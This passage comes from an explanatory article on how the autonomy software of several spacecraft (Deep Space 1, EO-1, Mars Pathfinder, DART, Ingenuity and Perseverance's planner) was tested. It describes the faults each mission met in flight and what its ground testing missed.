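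The failure depended on the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next period for photographing asteroids, and the length of the turn from the thrust direction to the first asteroid. Smith and colleagues write that an equation relating the three can identify the dangerous values. Presumably the failure occurred when the start-up and the turn only just fitted into the time available. The test generator used no information about such relations, and the team found the failure by luck while integrating the software.

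The share of triples that such tests cover depends on the number of values. With three parameters of two values each, four tests cover every pair and half of the eight triples. Real test sets can do better still. One set for spacecraft control, which engineers had designed by conventional methods, covered 94 percent of pairs, 83 percent of triples and 67 percent of four-way combinations, according to NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples*. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

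Testing pairs was a sensible place to start. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two parameters cause most software failures, and that nearly all failures involve between one and six. On Deep Space 1, the single-value tests found 104 of the 193 planner bugs that Smith and colleagues classify, and the all-pairs tests found another 25. Together, the two sets found 88 percent of the bugs that led to an incorrect plan or no plan in time, but only about half of the bugs in the planner's engine and interfaces, which fits the team's focus on models.

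Smith and colleagues infer that testing triples would have revealed even fewer additional bugs. That may be right, but the percentages are based only on known bugs. The testers had no measure of how much of the planner's behavior their tests covered, and they chose the values for each parameter largely by intuition.

The testers could probably have run a broader set of tests. They estimated that all-pairs tests of the full range of possible goals would have involved about 140 parameters, but would have needed only 175 tests with three values per parameter, or 337 with five. Most of the effort in testing the planner was people's time. One round took 5.6 work-weeks, but running the tests took only 0.1 of those. Updating the tests and tools after each change to the software took 3, and reviewing the results took 1.5.

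### Testing the moments when the plan changes

After March 1999 the team had no time to build a full set of tests around the two-day scenario, so it concentrated on the variation it considered most important, the time at which a failure might force the planner to make a new plan. The team designed the scenario to avoid the known harmful combinations whenever that happened, then tested whether the design worked.

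A new plan could start at any of the 172,800 seconds in two days, but starting a second earlier or later usually makes no real difference to the plan. Suppose a plan has room for a turn and a set of pictures only if it starts before 10:07. Plans that start at 10:01 and 10:05 then have the same structure, with slightly different times, and 10:07 is a boundary where the structure changes. Engineers who know the planner's model can look for such boundaries and test there.

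The team found 25 boundary times by hand and wrote 88 tests that started at, near or between them. Bernard and colleagues describe this as more than four orders of magnitude fewer than the number of possible start times. The reduction is actually about 2,000-fold, or a little over three orders of magnitude, which is still large.

The 88 tests revealed two new bugs. The team estimated from the results that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 percent of start times, or roughly 14 minutes out of the two days, and prepared contingency procedures for that case.

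This method used the team's knowledge much better than the all-pairs tests had, because it started from the structure of the problem. But it depended on people finding every boundary, and a missed one could leave a whole range of start times untested. It also could not have exposed the deadlock, because the dangerous gap occurred each time thread A ran through its loop, and no choice of start time could reliably place thread B's signal inside it.

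### The case for the test program

Ground tests found many faults. Bernard and colleagues count 580 problem reports in two years, including 233 about the planner and 100 about the executive, though some were reminders or change requests rather than bugs. Nayak and colleagues report more than 800 bugs in six months, while Havelund and colleagues report 100 to 200 in 18 months. The highest figure may include bugs that developers fixed without filing a report, which Nayak and colleagues say happened often. The count of 580 is the most useful because it is broken down by component.

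The planner, which worried the spacecraft team most, showed no faults in flight. The off-nominal tests on Papabed found no bugs either, probably because the team had tested the same responses thoroughly on Babybed. The pyramid seems to have worked as intended for faults that depend on the content of messages.

Muscettola argued that the deadlock showed why the team had tested the software in space "instead of only on the ground". Havelund and colleagues point out that Remote Agent was an experiment, so it did not have to meet the testing standards for regular flight software. These defenses are fair for a program that controllers could switch off with one command, on a spacecraft with no urgent maneuver to perform, but they would not excuse the same gap in testing for software on which a mission depended.

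A flight test is also a weak way to look for this kind of fault, because it adds only one more run and testers have no more control over the order of the threads in space than on the ground. If thread B had sent its signal a moment earlier or later, the two-day run might have finished without trouble, and the team would have had a perfect flight record for a program that could still deadlock.

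## What went wrong on other autonomous spacecraft?

In most published cases from other autonomous spacecraft, the hardware worked and the software acted on a mistaken rule, a wrong reading or a late signal. The longest record comes from Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), a NASA satellite that photographed volcanoes, floods and ice. Its planning software, CASPER, first had the satellite take and send home a picture in January 2004, ran it full time from January 2005 and stayed in use until 2017. NASA's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* counts about 25 anomalies in the 22 months to July 2005. The mission lost pictures in four of them.

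### Layers of checks on Earth Observing-1

CASPER kept its plan up to date by repairing it. It compared the plan with the satellite's latest state and listed the conflicts, which were places where the plan broke a rule. It then picked one conflict, resolved it by moving, adding or deleting an activity, and repeated this until none were left.

An executive called SCL turned each planned activity into commands. *Safe Agents in Space* reports that SCL checked the satellite's state three times for each command. It checked that the command's conditions were met before sending it, then that the command had arrived, and checked again when the effect was due. Below SCL, the satellite's basic flight software had its own fault protection, which could reject a dangerous command from any source.

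Specialists in each part of the satellite listed the hazards, and the team then built in every safeguard that took a reasonable effort. For example, a camera called Hyperion could overheat if it stayed on for more than 19 minutes, so the team covered that hazard four times:

- Operators checked that a command to switch the camera off followed each command to switch it on, within the limit.
- CASPER planned the two commands together as parts of one activity.
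- SCL timed how long the camera had been on and switched it off if necessary.
- Fault protection shut the camera down if it was still on.

The autonomy software ran on the data recorder's processor, separate from the satellite's main computer. It sent every command through a small gateway program that operators could close, much as on Deep Space 1.

The layers were not fully independent. To keep CASPER and SCL consistent, the team generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model, so a mistake in the model could be copied into the check meant to catch it. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, by Cichy, Chien and colleagues, contains what looks like an example. Its text states that Hyperion's cover must be open during a calibration, but both the rule in CASPER's model and the generated SCL check require it to be closed. This may be only a slip in the text, but the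 SCL check could not have shown which version was right because it was generated from the model.

SCL also skipped several checks for time-critical commands because readings from the satellite came too infrequently to complete them. According to NASA's validation report, SCL then issued commands much as a conventional sequence would.

The team wrote one independent check for ground tests, a program called the safety monitor. It scanned the software's commands only for violations of the safety rules. Its developers built it without knowing CASPER's or SCL's models.

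### Four anomalies in orbit

On April 1, 2004, EO-1 was to photograph Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, analyze the picture on board and request more pictures if the result was interesting enough. A preparatory step successfully copied the relevant data from the recorder into memory, but a bug in the flight software's time code made SCL's check time out, so SCL recorded a failure. Two analysis programs depended on this step. CASPER had already committed to running the first and could not withdraw it, so SCL blocked it. The second was due an hour later, so CASPER had time to delete it from the plan. As a result, the satellite analyzed nothing. Tran and colleagues suggest that the software check several readings before treating a step as failed.

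They also present this case as evidence that the layers kept the satellite safe. It does show that SCL could stop an activity when CASPER reacted too slowly. But both layers relied on the same wrong record, and the stopped activity was harmless. If the record had wrongly shown a success, both layers would have let the next step go ahead.

In mid-July 2004, SCL failed to start sending pictures to the ground because a rule in its model required the transmitter's voltage and current to be at the right levels before the transmitter could be switched on. Those readings are valid only once the transmitter is on, so the rule kept SCL from switching it on. Ground testing didn't reveal the mistake because the testbed had no transmitter and its simulator always showed the values for one that was on. Operators started the transmission by hand and received all the data. The team then removed the rule.

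SCL had also refused the plan's next command, to erase the pictures from the recorder, because the transmission was incomplete. This is better evidence for the value of the layers than the April case, because a correct rule kept a wrong one from causing the loss of the pictures.

On January 31, 2005, the satellite missed a scheduled contact with the ground because CASPER had deleted it. Several hours earlier, operators had made a contact that wasn't in CASPER's plan and switched the transmitter on by hand. CASPER's model allowed the transmitter to change only from off to on or from on to off. The next planned contact began by switching the transmitter on, which was now a conflict because it was already on. CASPER resolved the conflict by deleting the contact.

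The operators switched the transmitter off when they had finished, so the conflict would have disappeared without any repair. By then the contact was too close to its start time for CASPER to put it back safely. The team removed the rule after deciding that doing so posed no risk to the satellite. A more general fix would be to leave a conflict alone until it has to be resolved. The team had begun work on this but had not installed it on EO-1.

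On February 26, 2005, after EO-1 photographed part of Peru, SCL sent a command to close a camera cover. The cover closed, but the processor was so busy that SCL did not process the reading that confirmed it. SCL had the highest priority among the autonomy programs, but every task in the basic flight software ranked above it. SCL sent the command again, which did no harm because the cover was already closed. Tran and colleagues had not yet found what kept the processor so busy. Here too they recommend using a second reading, such as one that shows how far the cover is open.

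In the first three cases, the satellite failed to do something it should have done. That is usually safe in a stable orbit with several ground contacts a day, but not during a maneuver that has to happen on time.

### Wrong models and missing hardware

The team sorted its anomalies into four classes:

- **Modeling:** the rules in CASPER or SCL described the satellite incorrectly.
- **Software:** the code contained an ordinary programming error.
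- **Operator:** people on the ground made a mistake or changed the satellite's state in a way the software did not expect.
- **Hardware:** a part of the satellite failed, which was rare.

Tran and colleagues and NASA's validation report both state that modeling errors were the most common kind on EO-1. Both add that testing missed many of these errors because the team had no high-fidelity testbed and had to write simulators, some of whose assumptions were wrong.

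NASA's report describes 14 anomalies individually, and they do not quite match this ranking. It classes six as software errors, five as modeling errors and three as operator errors. Modeling could still rank first if it accounts for most of the roughly 11 other anomalies. The classes also overlap. The report counts the deleted contact as a modeling error although operators triggered it, and the team fixed two other "modeling" errors by changing the scheduling algorithm. The testbeds' role is clearer, because the report attributes several of the software errors to them as well.

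The testbeds were poor because the mission had saved money on them. Before launch, it did most of its testing on the satellite itself and kept only one small testbed. The autonomy team later paid several hundred thousand dollars for three better ones, according to Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*. The first took six months to arrive, and the last was not fully working for a year. Even these had no real cameras, transmitter or data recorder, and the gaps showed in orbit:

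- A camera rejected a command in September 2003 because one field was wrong. The simulated camera had not checked that field.
- The real cameras received commands several seconds later than the simulated ones, a serious delay for a picture that takes eight seconds.
- In early 2005, a new program wrote its results over part of CASPER's memory, and the planner later crashed. The testbed had no recorder to supply valid pictures, so tests of the program had not revealed the error.

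The testbeds also produced false alarms. In one set of ground tests, the main computer kept resetting itself, and the team eventually traced the resets to the testbed.

Running more tests could not make up for this, because a simulator whose transmitter is always on cannot expose a rule that fails when the transmitter is off. Cichy and colleagues report that the team simulated more than six years of operations in the first six months of testing. Each new version had to run without a failure for a simulated year on workstations, but for only a week on the flight testbeds.

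Some of the trouble came from the planner itself. On February 21, 2005, CASPER began deleting every picture from its schedule, and the mission lost 11. While resolving an overlap between two pictures, CASPER had left the satellite in a state that conflicted with every later picture. Operators noticed when the expected pictures did not arrive. A similar error in June left a camera cover open, and CASPER again started deleting pictures. The plan still contained a command to turn the satellite back toward Earth. Before carrying out that command, SCL found the cover open and closed it, which also cleared the conflict.

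The team could trace such errors because CASPER's telemetry recorded each change to the plan and each unexpected reading, so engineers could replay the flight on the ground. Tran, Chien and colleagues explain in *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning* that all this had to fit into 248-byte packets. Each packet also included a counter that kept rising as long as the planner was active. But if the planner got stuck in an endless loop, the telemetry could not show where.

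One of the software errors was a race condition. In May 2005, a new ground procedure deleted a file of goals while the planner, CASPER, was still reading it. CASPER stopped, and the autonomy software failed to start the next two scheduled contacts. Operators started the second one by hand. The deletion would have been harmless after CASPER had finished reading. Nobody had tested a deletion during reading on the ground. The team could not patch the file-reading code, which came from another supplier, so they changed the procedure instead.

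### Busy processors on Earth Observing-1 and Mars Pathfinder

In November 2003, the data recorder shut down near the end of CASPER's first attempt to take a picture. The team could not reproduce the problem on the testbed, where the processor load reached only 80 percent. Flight data showed that the load had reached 100 percent in orbit, which left a non-urgent routine that scans the memory for errors without processor time for more than eight seconds. This triggered a fault response that shut the recorder down. The available documentation did not mention the response, and engineers found it by reading the code.

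According to Chien and colleagues, the team had agreed to fly again after three weeks even if it had not found the cause. Under this plan, it would then photograph a ground station so that engineers would have live telemetry if the recorder switched off again. This was a sensible way to learn from a fault that the testbed could not reproduce, but the engineers found the cause after two and a half weeks.

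The Mars Pathfinder lander had a related problem in 1997. It had no onboard planner, but its flight software ran many threads with different priorities. A few days after it landed on July 4, its computer began resetting itself. Jones (1997) reports in *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder* that each reset lost data. Reeves explains the fault and his JPL team's fix in *Priority Inversion*.

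In a priority inversion, an urgent thread has to wait for a less important one. The processor normally runs the most urgent thread that is ready. A thread that uses shared data first takes a lock, which keeps other threads out until it has finished. The trouble develops like this:

1. A low-priority thread takes a lock. On Pathfinder, the problem arose during the collection of weather data.
2. An urgent thread needs the same lock and has to wait.
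3. A medium-priority thread that does not need the lock interrupts the low-priority thread.
4. The low-priority thread cannot run, so it cannot release the lock. The urgent thread now has to wait for the medium-priority thread as well.

Unlike a deadlock, this delay ends when the medium-priority work is finished. If that took too long on Pathfinder, the computer reset itself. The remedy, priority inheritance, temporarily gives the thread holding the lock the priority of the most urgent thread waiting for it, so medium-priority threads can no longer interrupt the holder. Pathfinder's team had protected several other locks this way, but this one was inside a commercial operating system whose supplier had left the option off to improve performance. Reeves writes that the team missed it.

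The team had seen the problem before the landing but could not reproduce it, and it prioritized the entry and landing software. Its tests before launch had covered only what it considered the best case for data rates and scientific work. The radio link on Mars was even better than expected, so the lander did more science and its medium-priority threads were busier, which made the fault more likely.

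After the resets began, engineers repeatedly ran the same activities in the laboratory with a tool that logged what the threads were doing. They reproduced and diagnosed the fault in under 18 hours. This suggests that the earlier attempts had lacked the right workload, and that repeating them might not have helped.

The fix changed one setting, but that setting applied to every lock of that type created afterward. The team asked the supplier to analyze the side effects and tested the system extensively before changing the software on Mars. It had time to do so because it had designed the lander to survive resets, even several during the descent. The software could also resume an interrupted activity, although the team did not use that feature until later in the mission. Reeves therefore defends the decision to leave the fault until after the landing. His argument is strong for the resets,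 but it assumes that the team correctly guessed the consequences of a fault it could not yet explain.

### The DART collision

DART was a NASA spacecraft designed to approach a satellite called MUBLCOM without help from the ground. It had no onboard planner and followed a fixed, timed sequence of commands, using software adapted from a launch rocket. It launched on April 15, 2005, and collided with MUBLCOM less than 11 hours later. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* describes a chain of causes and concludes that removing any one of the immediate ones would have prevented the mishap.

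The navigation software kept an estimate of DART's position and speed and compared it with measurements from a GPS receiver. It went wrong in a cycle:

1. The estimated and measured positions differed too much, so the software discarded its estimate and started again from the GPS measurements.
2. The measured velocity was off by about 0.6 meters per second, so the new estimate also drifted away from the measured position. An uncorrected error of that size adds up to 108 meters in three minutes.
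3. A setting called the gain determined how much weight the measurements had. It was too low for them to pull the estimate back.
4. The difference reached the limit again, and the software restarted from the same faulty velocity.

This happened about every three minutes throughout the mission. DART kept using wrong data to correct its course with its thrusters, and used far more fuel than planned.

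The simulations had not shown this because they assumed that the receiver measured velocity perfectly. The team knew about the error in the real receiver, but most members thought the software did not use the velocity measurement. A poorly documented change had made the software use it after each restart. The design was required to tolerate errors of up to 2 meters per second, but it could not handle an error of less than 1 meter per second.

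The low gain also came from a simulation problem. Engineers discovered a missing unit conversion in one of their models after finishing most of the hardware tests. After they corrected it, the simulations indicated that a lower gain would work better, so they changed the setting shortly before launch. Under schedule pressure, they did not test the change properly with the flight hardware and software. Investigators later used preflight data to show that the original gain would have broken the cycle. Correcting one error had led the engineers to a worse setting because the simulations still contained another.

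As DART approached MUBLCOM, a second sensor was supposed to start measuring the distance between them. The software would switch this function on only if DART passed through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 meters in radius, located 200 meters behind the satellite. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 meters. The sensor then supplied accurate directions to MUBLCOM but no distance, so DART steered straight at the satellite.

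DART's collision avoidance system activated 83 seconds before the spacecraft hit MUBLCOM at 1.5 meters per second. But it used the same navigation data as the rest of the software, and at impact those data placed DART 130 meters away from MUBLCOM and retreating. As on EO-1 in April 2004, a second check could not correct an error in data that it shared with the first. NASA's investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this kind use completely independent sensors to avoid collisions. They also found that the team had analyzed what would happen if a navigation component failed completely, but not if it worked badly.

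Operators noticed irregular navigation and high fuel use before the collision, but they could not intervene because DART could not receive commands. Its designers thought this fitted the aim of demonstrating autonomy. Deep Space 1 and EO-1 both flew autonomous software that operators could switch off, so the restriction was unnecessary. No safeguard prevented the collision. Its low speed probably helped keep DART and MUBLCOM from breaking up, and MUBLCOM worked again after an automatic reset.

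### Ingenuity's failed takeoffs

Ingenuity was a small helicopter that NASA began testing on Mars in April 2021. It had no onboard planner, but it had to control its flight without help from Earth. On April 9, a high-speed test of its rotors ended early because a watchdog timer expired (JPL, 2021). A watchdog timer interrupts an activity if expected signals do not arrive on time. Ingenuity's was on a separate chip that monitored the flight-control processors. According to NASA's *Flight 8 Success, Software Updates, and Next Steps* (2021), it detected timing violations when the software tried to switch to flight mode. The watchdog blocked the switch, so the rotors could not reach full speed.

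The team could fix the problem either by adding a few commands to shift the timing slightly or by modifying and reinstalling the flight-control software, which NASA described as stable for close to two years. It chose to add the commands, although each takeoff would still have a 15 percent chance of failing. One failed on April 29, before the fourth flight, and the team planned to try again the next day (SciTechDaily, 2021). If attempts are independent, two in a row fail only about 2 percent of the time.

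Relying on the workaround instead of updating the software was reasonable because a failed attempt left the Ingenuity helicopter safely on the ground and caused little more than a delay, while a faulty update could have ended the mission. The managers of Deep Space 1 had made a similar choice when they left a known bug in place rather than install a new patch. Ingenuity's team had better evidence because it had tried its workaround on both Earth and Mars. In June the team installed a permanent fix, tested it with a slow spin of the rotors and then completed the eighth flight.

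Another timing fault was more dangerous because it occurred in the air. During its sixth flight, on May 22, Ingenuity rocked back and forth, tilting more than 20 degrees, according to NASA. The navigation system had lost some of its camera images, which disrupted the timing of the rest. The team suspected that taking large color pictures had overloaded the processor. Ingenuity landed safely, and the team took no color pictures on the next two flights while it prepared a software update to detect and correct for lost images.

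### What the published cases have in common

These cases are a selected sample, so they are better evidence of how autonomous spacecraft fail than of how often. NASA's validation report describes only 14 of EO-1's roughly 25 anomalies, and not the closing of the camera cover in February 2005. Tran and colleagues include that incident in a paper about safe design, but not the loss of 11 pictures five days earlier. NASA initially withheld the full DART report, although NASA Watch later noted that it was online. Faults that nobody noticed are also missing from the sample.

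The table includes the main cases. "Not stated" means that the published accounts do not explain why ground tests missed the fault.

| Case | Cause | What the test setup lacked | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1, November 2003 | A busy processor triggered an undocumented fault response | The full processor load of the flight | The software ran apart from the main computer |
| EO-1, April 2004 | A time bug made a successful step look failed | Not stated | The satellite skipped only an optional analysis |
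| EO-1, July 2004 | A rule required a reading that is valid only once the transmitter is on | A transmitter, or a simulator that could show it switched off | SCL refused to erase the pictures, and operators sent them by hand |
| EO-1, January 2005 | A rule did not allow for operators using the transmitter by hand | Not stated | Later contacts stayed in the plan |
| EO-1, February 21, 2005 | The planner left the satellite in a state that conflicted with all later pictures | Not stated | Operators stopped the software, after 11 pictures were lost |
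| EO-1, February 26, 2005 | A busy processor hid a confirmation | Not stated | Repeating the command was harmless |
| Mars Pathfinder, 1997 | Priority inversion | Data rates and workloads as high as those on Mars | The lander could survive resets |
| DART, 2005 | A velocity error and a low gain kept the navigation data wrong | A realistic velocity error, and a proper test of the new gain | Probably the low speed of the impact |
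| Ingenuity, April 2021 | Timing violations during the switch to flight mode | Not stated | The watchdog stopped the takeoff on the ground |

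## Why has the planner on the Perseverance rover had few anomalies?

The planner on Perseverance has had few serious anomalies, probably because it makes limited decisions within plans that people write and check every few days. Its designers also kept the algorithm simple, and its testers had a near copy of the rover and more than a year of data from Mars. The planner had all these advantages at once, so the flight record alone cannot show how much each one contributed.

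### The record so far

On October 5, 2023, the planner replaced a method in which a sequence from the ground fixed the time of every activity, nap and heating period. According to Chien, it had carried out 384 plans covering 656 Martian days by September 25, 2025. It had completed 10,688 scheduling cycles, each of which builds or revises the schedule, and run 11,864 activities. Chien reports very few anomalies, none of which made operators return to the old method. Chien later reported totals of more than 400 plans and 700 Martian days by December 2025.

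The planner was not in control the whole time. Operators returned to the old method in November 2023, when the Sun came between Earth and Mars and disrupted radio contact, and they also use it for software updates. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, add that a rover in safe mode needs the old method. The record therefore doesn't show how the planner would behave after the most serious faults.

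The number of anomalies depends on what is counted. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, lists 25 anomaly reports related to the new system since October 2023, out of 159 for the whole mission. His count includes ground tools and procedures as well as the planner. Six of the 25 involved activities that failed. Waldram attributes one and a half of these to the planner's own software, three and a half to heating data prepared on the ground, and one to a ground tool. The halves presumably come from one failure that had two causes.

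Gaines (2025), in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*, counts only flaws in the planner's software and finds five in roughly the first year. The rover lost an activity in two of these cases. In one, the planner failed to schedule the activity, though its software was not the only cause. In the other, operators activated a plan in an unusual way, over a UHF radio link, which exposed a flaw that made the rover reject the plan file. Like the failures on earlier spacecraft, this one appeared when operations departed from routine.

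Earth Observing-1 had about 25 anomalies in 22 months and lost pictures in four of them. Perseverance had 25 reports and six failed activities in about a year and a half, numbers that do not look unusually low by comparison. The two teams may have used different thresholds for reporting a problem, and Waldram deliberately counted broadly. Still, "few anomalies" is a fairer description of the planner's code than of the whole system around it.

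The planner seems to have had no larger problem since then. Maimone, Verma and colleagues describe the rover's difficulties from September 2024 to December 2025 in *Roving on the Edge*, including slippery slopes, worn brakes, arm faults and a co-processor with unreliable memory. They don't trace any of these to the planner. But they work on driving, the arm and sampling, so their paper may not list every scheduling fault.

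The old method had also caused faults. Operators predicted how long a motor would take to warm up, and the activity failed if the motor was still too cold when that time was up. In *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, Verma, Maimone and colleagues report eight such failures between Martian days 142 and 777 of the mission. On day 1250, part of the arm took almost 30 minutes longer to warm up than the models predicted. The planner delayed the arm activity until the motors were ready, and the drive planned for later still fitted into the day. Verma and colleagues estimate that this avoided two rounds of recovery planning.

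The planner also limited the effects of faults in other parts of the rover. On days 942 and 947, fault protection interrupted the collection of a rock sample. The planner dropped the activities that depended on the collection, along with their heating, and let the computer sleep. Each time, this saved nearly 40 percent of the battery's charge. The next plan had enough energy for a third attempt, which succeeded, and for a drive of more than 300 meters.

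### A planner that never undoes a choice

The planner schedules activities in order of priority. For each one, it calculates when the activity could start without breaking a rule or using too much power, then picks a time. It never moves an activity it has already placed. Programmers call this a greedy algorithm.

Suppose a long set of pictures has top priority and can start at any time between 10:00 and 12:00, while a weather measurement has to start at 10:00, and the two cannot run together. If Perseverance's planner schedules the pictures for 10:00, it leaves the measurement out, because it cannot backtrack and move the pictures later to fit in both.

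Because Perseverance's planner does not backtrack, the rover misses some activities, but the planner's behavior is much easier to predict. The planner on Deep Space 1 could backtrack, and in ground tests it sometimes kept searching until its time ran out, a failure that Perseverance's planner cannot have. Its ground counterpart uses the same algorithm, so operators can see in advance which activities might not fit and change those activities' priorities or time limits.

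The team also proved that scheduling always ends, by showing that the size of the input limits the work in each part of the algorithm. An early version calculated heating times with a root-finding method, which repeatedly improves an estimate until it is close enough. This method prevented the proof, so the team replaced it with a table, in which looking up a value takes the same short time whatever the temperature.

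An algorithm that is proven to end could still take too long, such as an hour, so the team also wrote a formula for the number of steps. In the version that Reich and Chien published, the fastest-growing term simplifies to (8 + 128(1 + p)³)n³, where n is the number of activities and p is the number of heating periods. Doubling n while p stays the same multiplies this term by eight. That growth is steep, but a search through every combination of choices can double its work with each added activity.

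Limiting how many activities the planner schedules at once also limits its running time. Operators can send up to 100 activities, but the planner starts with a smaller group and adds more as it completes the earlier ones. The team designed for an estimated 30 seconds per schedule, with an upper limit of 60 seconds. In flight, the average has been six seconds, according to Gaines, compared with 50 to 90 minutes for a plan on Deep Space 1. Another safeguard limits how often the planner runs, so that other programs get enough processor time.

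The team also left out features to keep the planner easy to test. The rover keeps working while the planner computes a new schedule, so the planner sets aside a "commit window" during which the rover carries out only activities it has already committed to. The window has a fixed length, so some of it is wasted if the planner finishes early. The team developed a way to predict the computing time and adjust the window, but rejected it because the gain did not justify the extra code and verification. A separate program, the plan controller, recovers some of the lost time by starting activities early when it can.

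The team also left some finished features switched off, such as the planner's ability to lengthen an activity when there is time to spare or aim for a preferred start time. Waldram explains that the benefits of these features did not outweigh the work of testing them and preparing operators to use them. Similarly, when the mission installed an update to other software in August 2025, it kept new driving features disabled until engineers had tested them.

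None of this rules out a deadlock like the one on Deep Space 1. The planner and the plan controller are separate tasks that share a processor with about 90 others. A proof that one algorithm ends does not show that two tasks will never wait for each other. The simple algorithm explains why the planner has not got stuck searching, but it explains the absence of timing faults much less well.

### Testing one capability at a time

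The teams behind Earth Observing-1 and IPEX, a small satellite with the same planning software, had mostly tested whole scenarios, running the expected course of events and then varying it. Reich and Chien considered this insufficient for Perseverance because the rover is more complex than either satellite, its surroundings change more, and its activities are harder to predict.

Testing therefore focused on individual capabilities, such as managing the battery, heating motors or handing over from one plan to the next. Engineers wrote 182 test cases and based them on realistic situations where they could. One case from Parjan and Gaines (2024), in *In OBP We Trust*, shows how this worked. The test plan had five activities, A to E:

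- C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished.
- D could run once C had finished, or if the planner had left C out.
- E depended on D in the same way.

The tester made A fail, and the planner correctly removed C and still ran D and E. Operators planned to link the steps of real drives the same way, so that one failure would not cancel everything after it. In a related test, an engineer made A fail after the planner had committed to B, a situation like the one on Earth Observing-1 in April 2004.

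Heating was the hardest part to test. The time a motor needs to warm up depends on the time of day, two activities may share the same heating, and a different computer controls the heaters while the main one sleeps. Testers fed in false temperatures and changed the heating tables to force the planner into unusual cases. Several of the most critical faults they found involved heating. Heating problems also caused more than half of the later activity failures on Mars.

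The team used four testbeds:

| Testbed | What was real | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Plansim | The planner's software | Drafting test cases quickly |
| Workstation Test Set | All the flight software | Most of the formal tests |
| Mission System Testbed | The flight software and flight computer | Tests of performance and of some heating functions |
| Vehicle System Testbed | A nearly identical rover | Complete operations, including driving |

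Most formal tests ran on workstations with a simulated computer, as on Deep Space 1, so they were weak evidence about the timing of tasks on the rover. But the workstations ran the real flight software around the planner, unlike Deep Space 1's cheapest testbeds. Perseverance's testers could also use a whole rover to look for mistakes in their simulators, whereas on Earth Observing-1 such mistakes were not all caught before the software ran in orbit.

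Perseverance landed in February 2021, and the team did most of the testing for the planner's first release in spring 2022. By then the team had about 500 Martian days of real plans, with records of activity durations, temperatures and battery charge. Engineers converted some of these plans into a form the planner could use and ran them in simulation.

Because the team could test the planner on real plans from before it took control, they dropped formal Monte Carlo testing, in which a program runs a scenario many times with randomly chosen conditions. Reich and Chien write that such tests would have been critical if the planner had been in control from landing. Real plans are better evidence about ordinary days because nobody has to guess the conditions. But they contain only combinations of conditions that had already occurred, and all of them came from days on which activities started at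 fixed times. Random tests could have covered rarer combinations, so neither method fully replaces the other.

Testing uncovered 59 problems, compared with six in flight by February 2025. As on Deep Space 1, the team sometimes gave operators a rule that avoided the fault instead of changing the code.

### From half an hour to every day

The team gave the planner control in stages. In July and November 2022, it drove the test rover on Earth through parts of a normal operating cycle. Three trials on Mars followed between May and July 2023:

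1. The planner took control for about 30 minutes. It ran dummy activities, which moved nothing, and showed that it could start them early or late, stop one that ran too long and hand back control.
2. It managed sleep and heating in a plan that also contained communication periods, again with dummy activities.
3. It controlled the rover for a whole Martian day, with real scientific and engineering work.

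Waldram explains that the three trials were mainly meant to check that the results of the many simulation tests also held on the real rover. A half-hour trial could check this for basic functions at little risk. The trials were too short to provide much evidence about rare faults.

In August 2023, the operations staff rehearsed with the test rover for two weeks, keeping their normal roles and deadlines. They used the results of one simulated Martian day to plan the next. The rehearsal fully met every listed objective except keeping the heating going while one plan replaced another, which it met partly. More than 150 people had also taken a seven-session course with over ten hours of material. For about the first six months of operations, each shift included a specialist who understood the planner's behavior.

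The planner's first release kept activities in the order operators had chosen and changed only their timing. The planner gained more freedom only after months of regular use, when a later release, complete by May 2024, let it change the order and add optional activities if there was enough energy.

### Which explanation fits best?

The operators' daily work probably explains much of why the planner has had few anomalies. The 384 plans covered an average of 1.7 Martian days each, so the operators soon had a chance to correct anything that went wrong. They also chose the activities and wrote the command sequences that the planner started. The planner scheduled the activities and checked whether they fitted, but it could not replace a planned drive with drilling a rock.

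The operators' habits also removed many possible outcomes. For example, Hazelrig and colleagues note that most cameras work only in daylight, and that the instruments on the mast cannot work while the arm is placing an instrument on a rock. The team once intended to simulate every way a plan might turn out, but it now simulates the most likely one and deals with other problems if they occur. This works because the remaining outcomes are similar and several layers of protection lie beneath the planner. The rover's ordinary software still checks each activity for conflicts, and the planner has no control over the communication periods.

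Waldram reports that teams on the ground caught far more problems than appeared on the rover, some of them in the simulation that operators run before they send a plan. The planner's good record is therefore partly due to a check that people repeat for every plan. A planner that received only a broad goal, as Remote Agent did, would get less help from such a check.

The team's familiarity with the rover must have helped too, since the rover had been on Mars for more than two and a half years when the planner took over. But familiarity cannot be enough by itself, because Earth Observing-1 had also been flying for years before its planner took over, and its team still had to work with simulators that left out important hardware. The Perseverance team had both the experience and the equipment to make use of it.

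Another weakness of the published record is that it comes entirely from the laboratory that built and operates the planner. Chien calls the approach "overwhelmingly successful", but the underlying anomaly reports are not public. Hazelrig and colleagues at the same laboratory are fairly open about what went wrong, though. They admit that the mission still uses three power models that disagree, and that heating workarounds can make the rover's behavior look physically impossible to operators. It seems unlikely that they would hide a major failure, but outsiders cannot check how they classified the smaller ones.

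The claim that no anomaly forced a return to the old method is also less informative than it sounds, because returning was a choice, and keeping both methods ready would have meant maintaining two sets of procedures and training people in both. Before the release, the criteria for going back included the half-joking line "If thermal even so much as looks at us weirdly". Heating problems did then cause several activities to fail, and the mission kept using the planner. That was reasonable, given the energy it saved and the small effect of each failure, but it means the absence of a return reflects the planner's overall value as much as its reliability.

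## Can exhaustive checking find what testing misses?

Model checking, which automatically examines every reachable state of a simplified model of a program, can find faults like the deadlock on Deep Space 1. In 1997 it found a fault with the same pattern in another part of the same program. But it covers only the code that someone has modeled and the properties that someone has written down, and the 1997 model did not include the code that failed in flight.

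### The 1997 study of the executive

In April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center used a model checker called SPIN to examine the part of Remote Agent's executive that keeps tasks from interfering with each other. A task that needs the camera on, for example, first enters this condition in a lock table so that no other task can switch the camera off. A separate thread, the daemon, compares the lock table with a database of the spacecraft's actual state. If a locked condition no longer holds, the daemon interrupts the tasks that depend on it.

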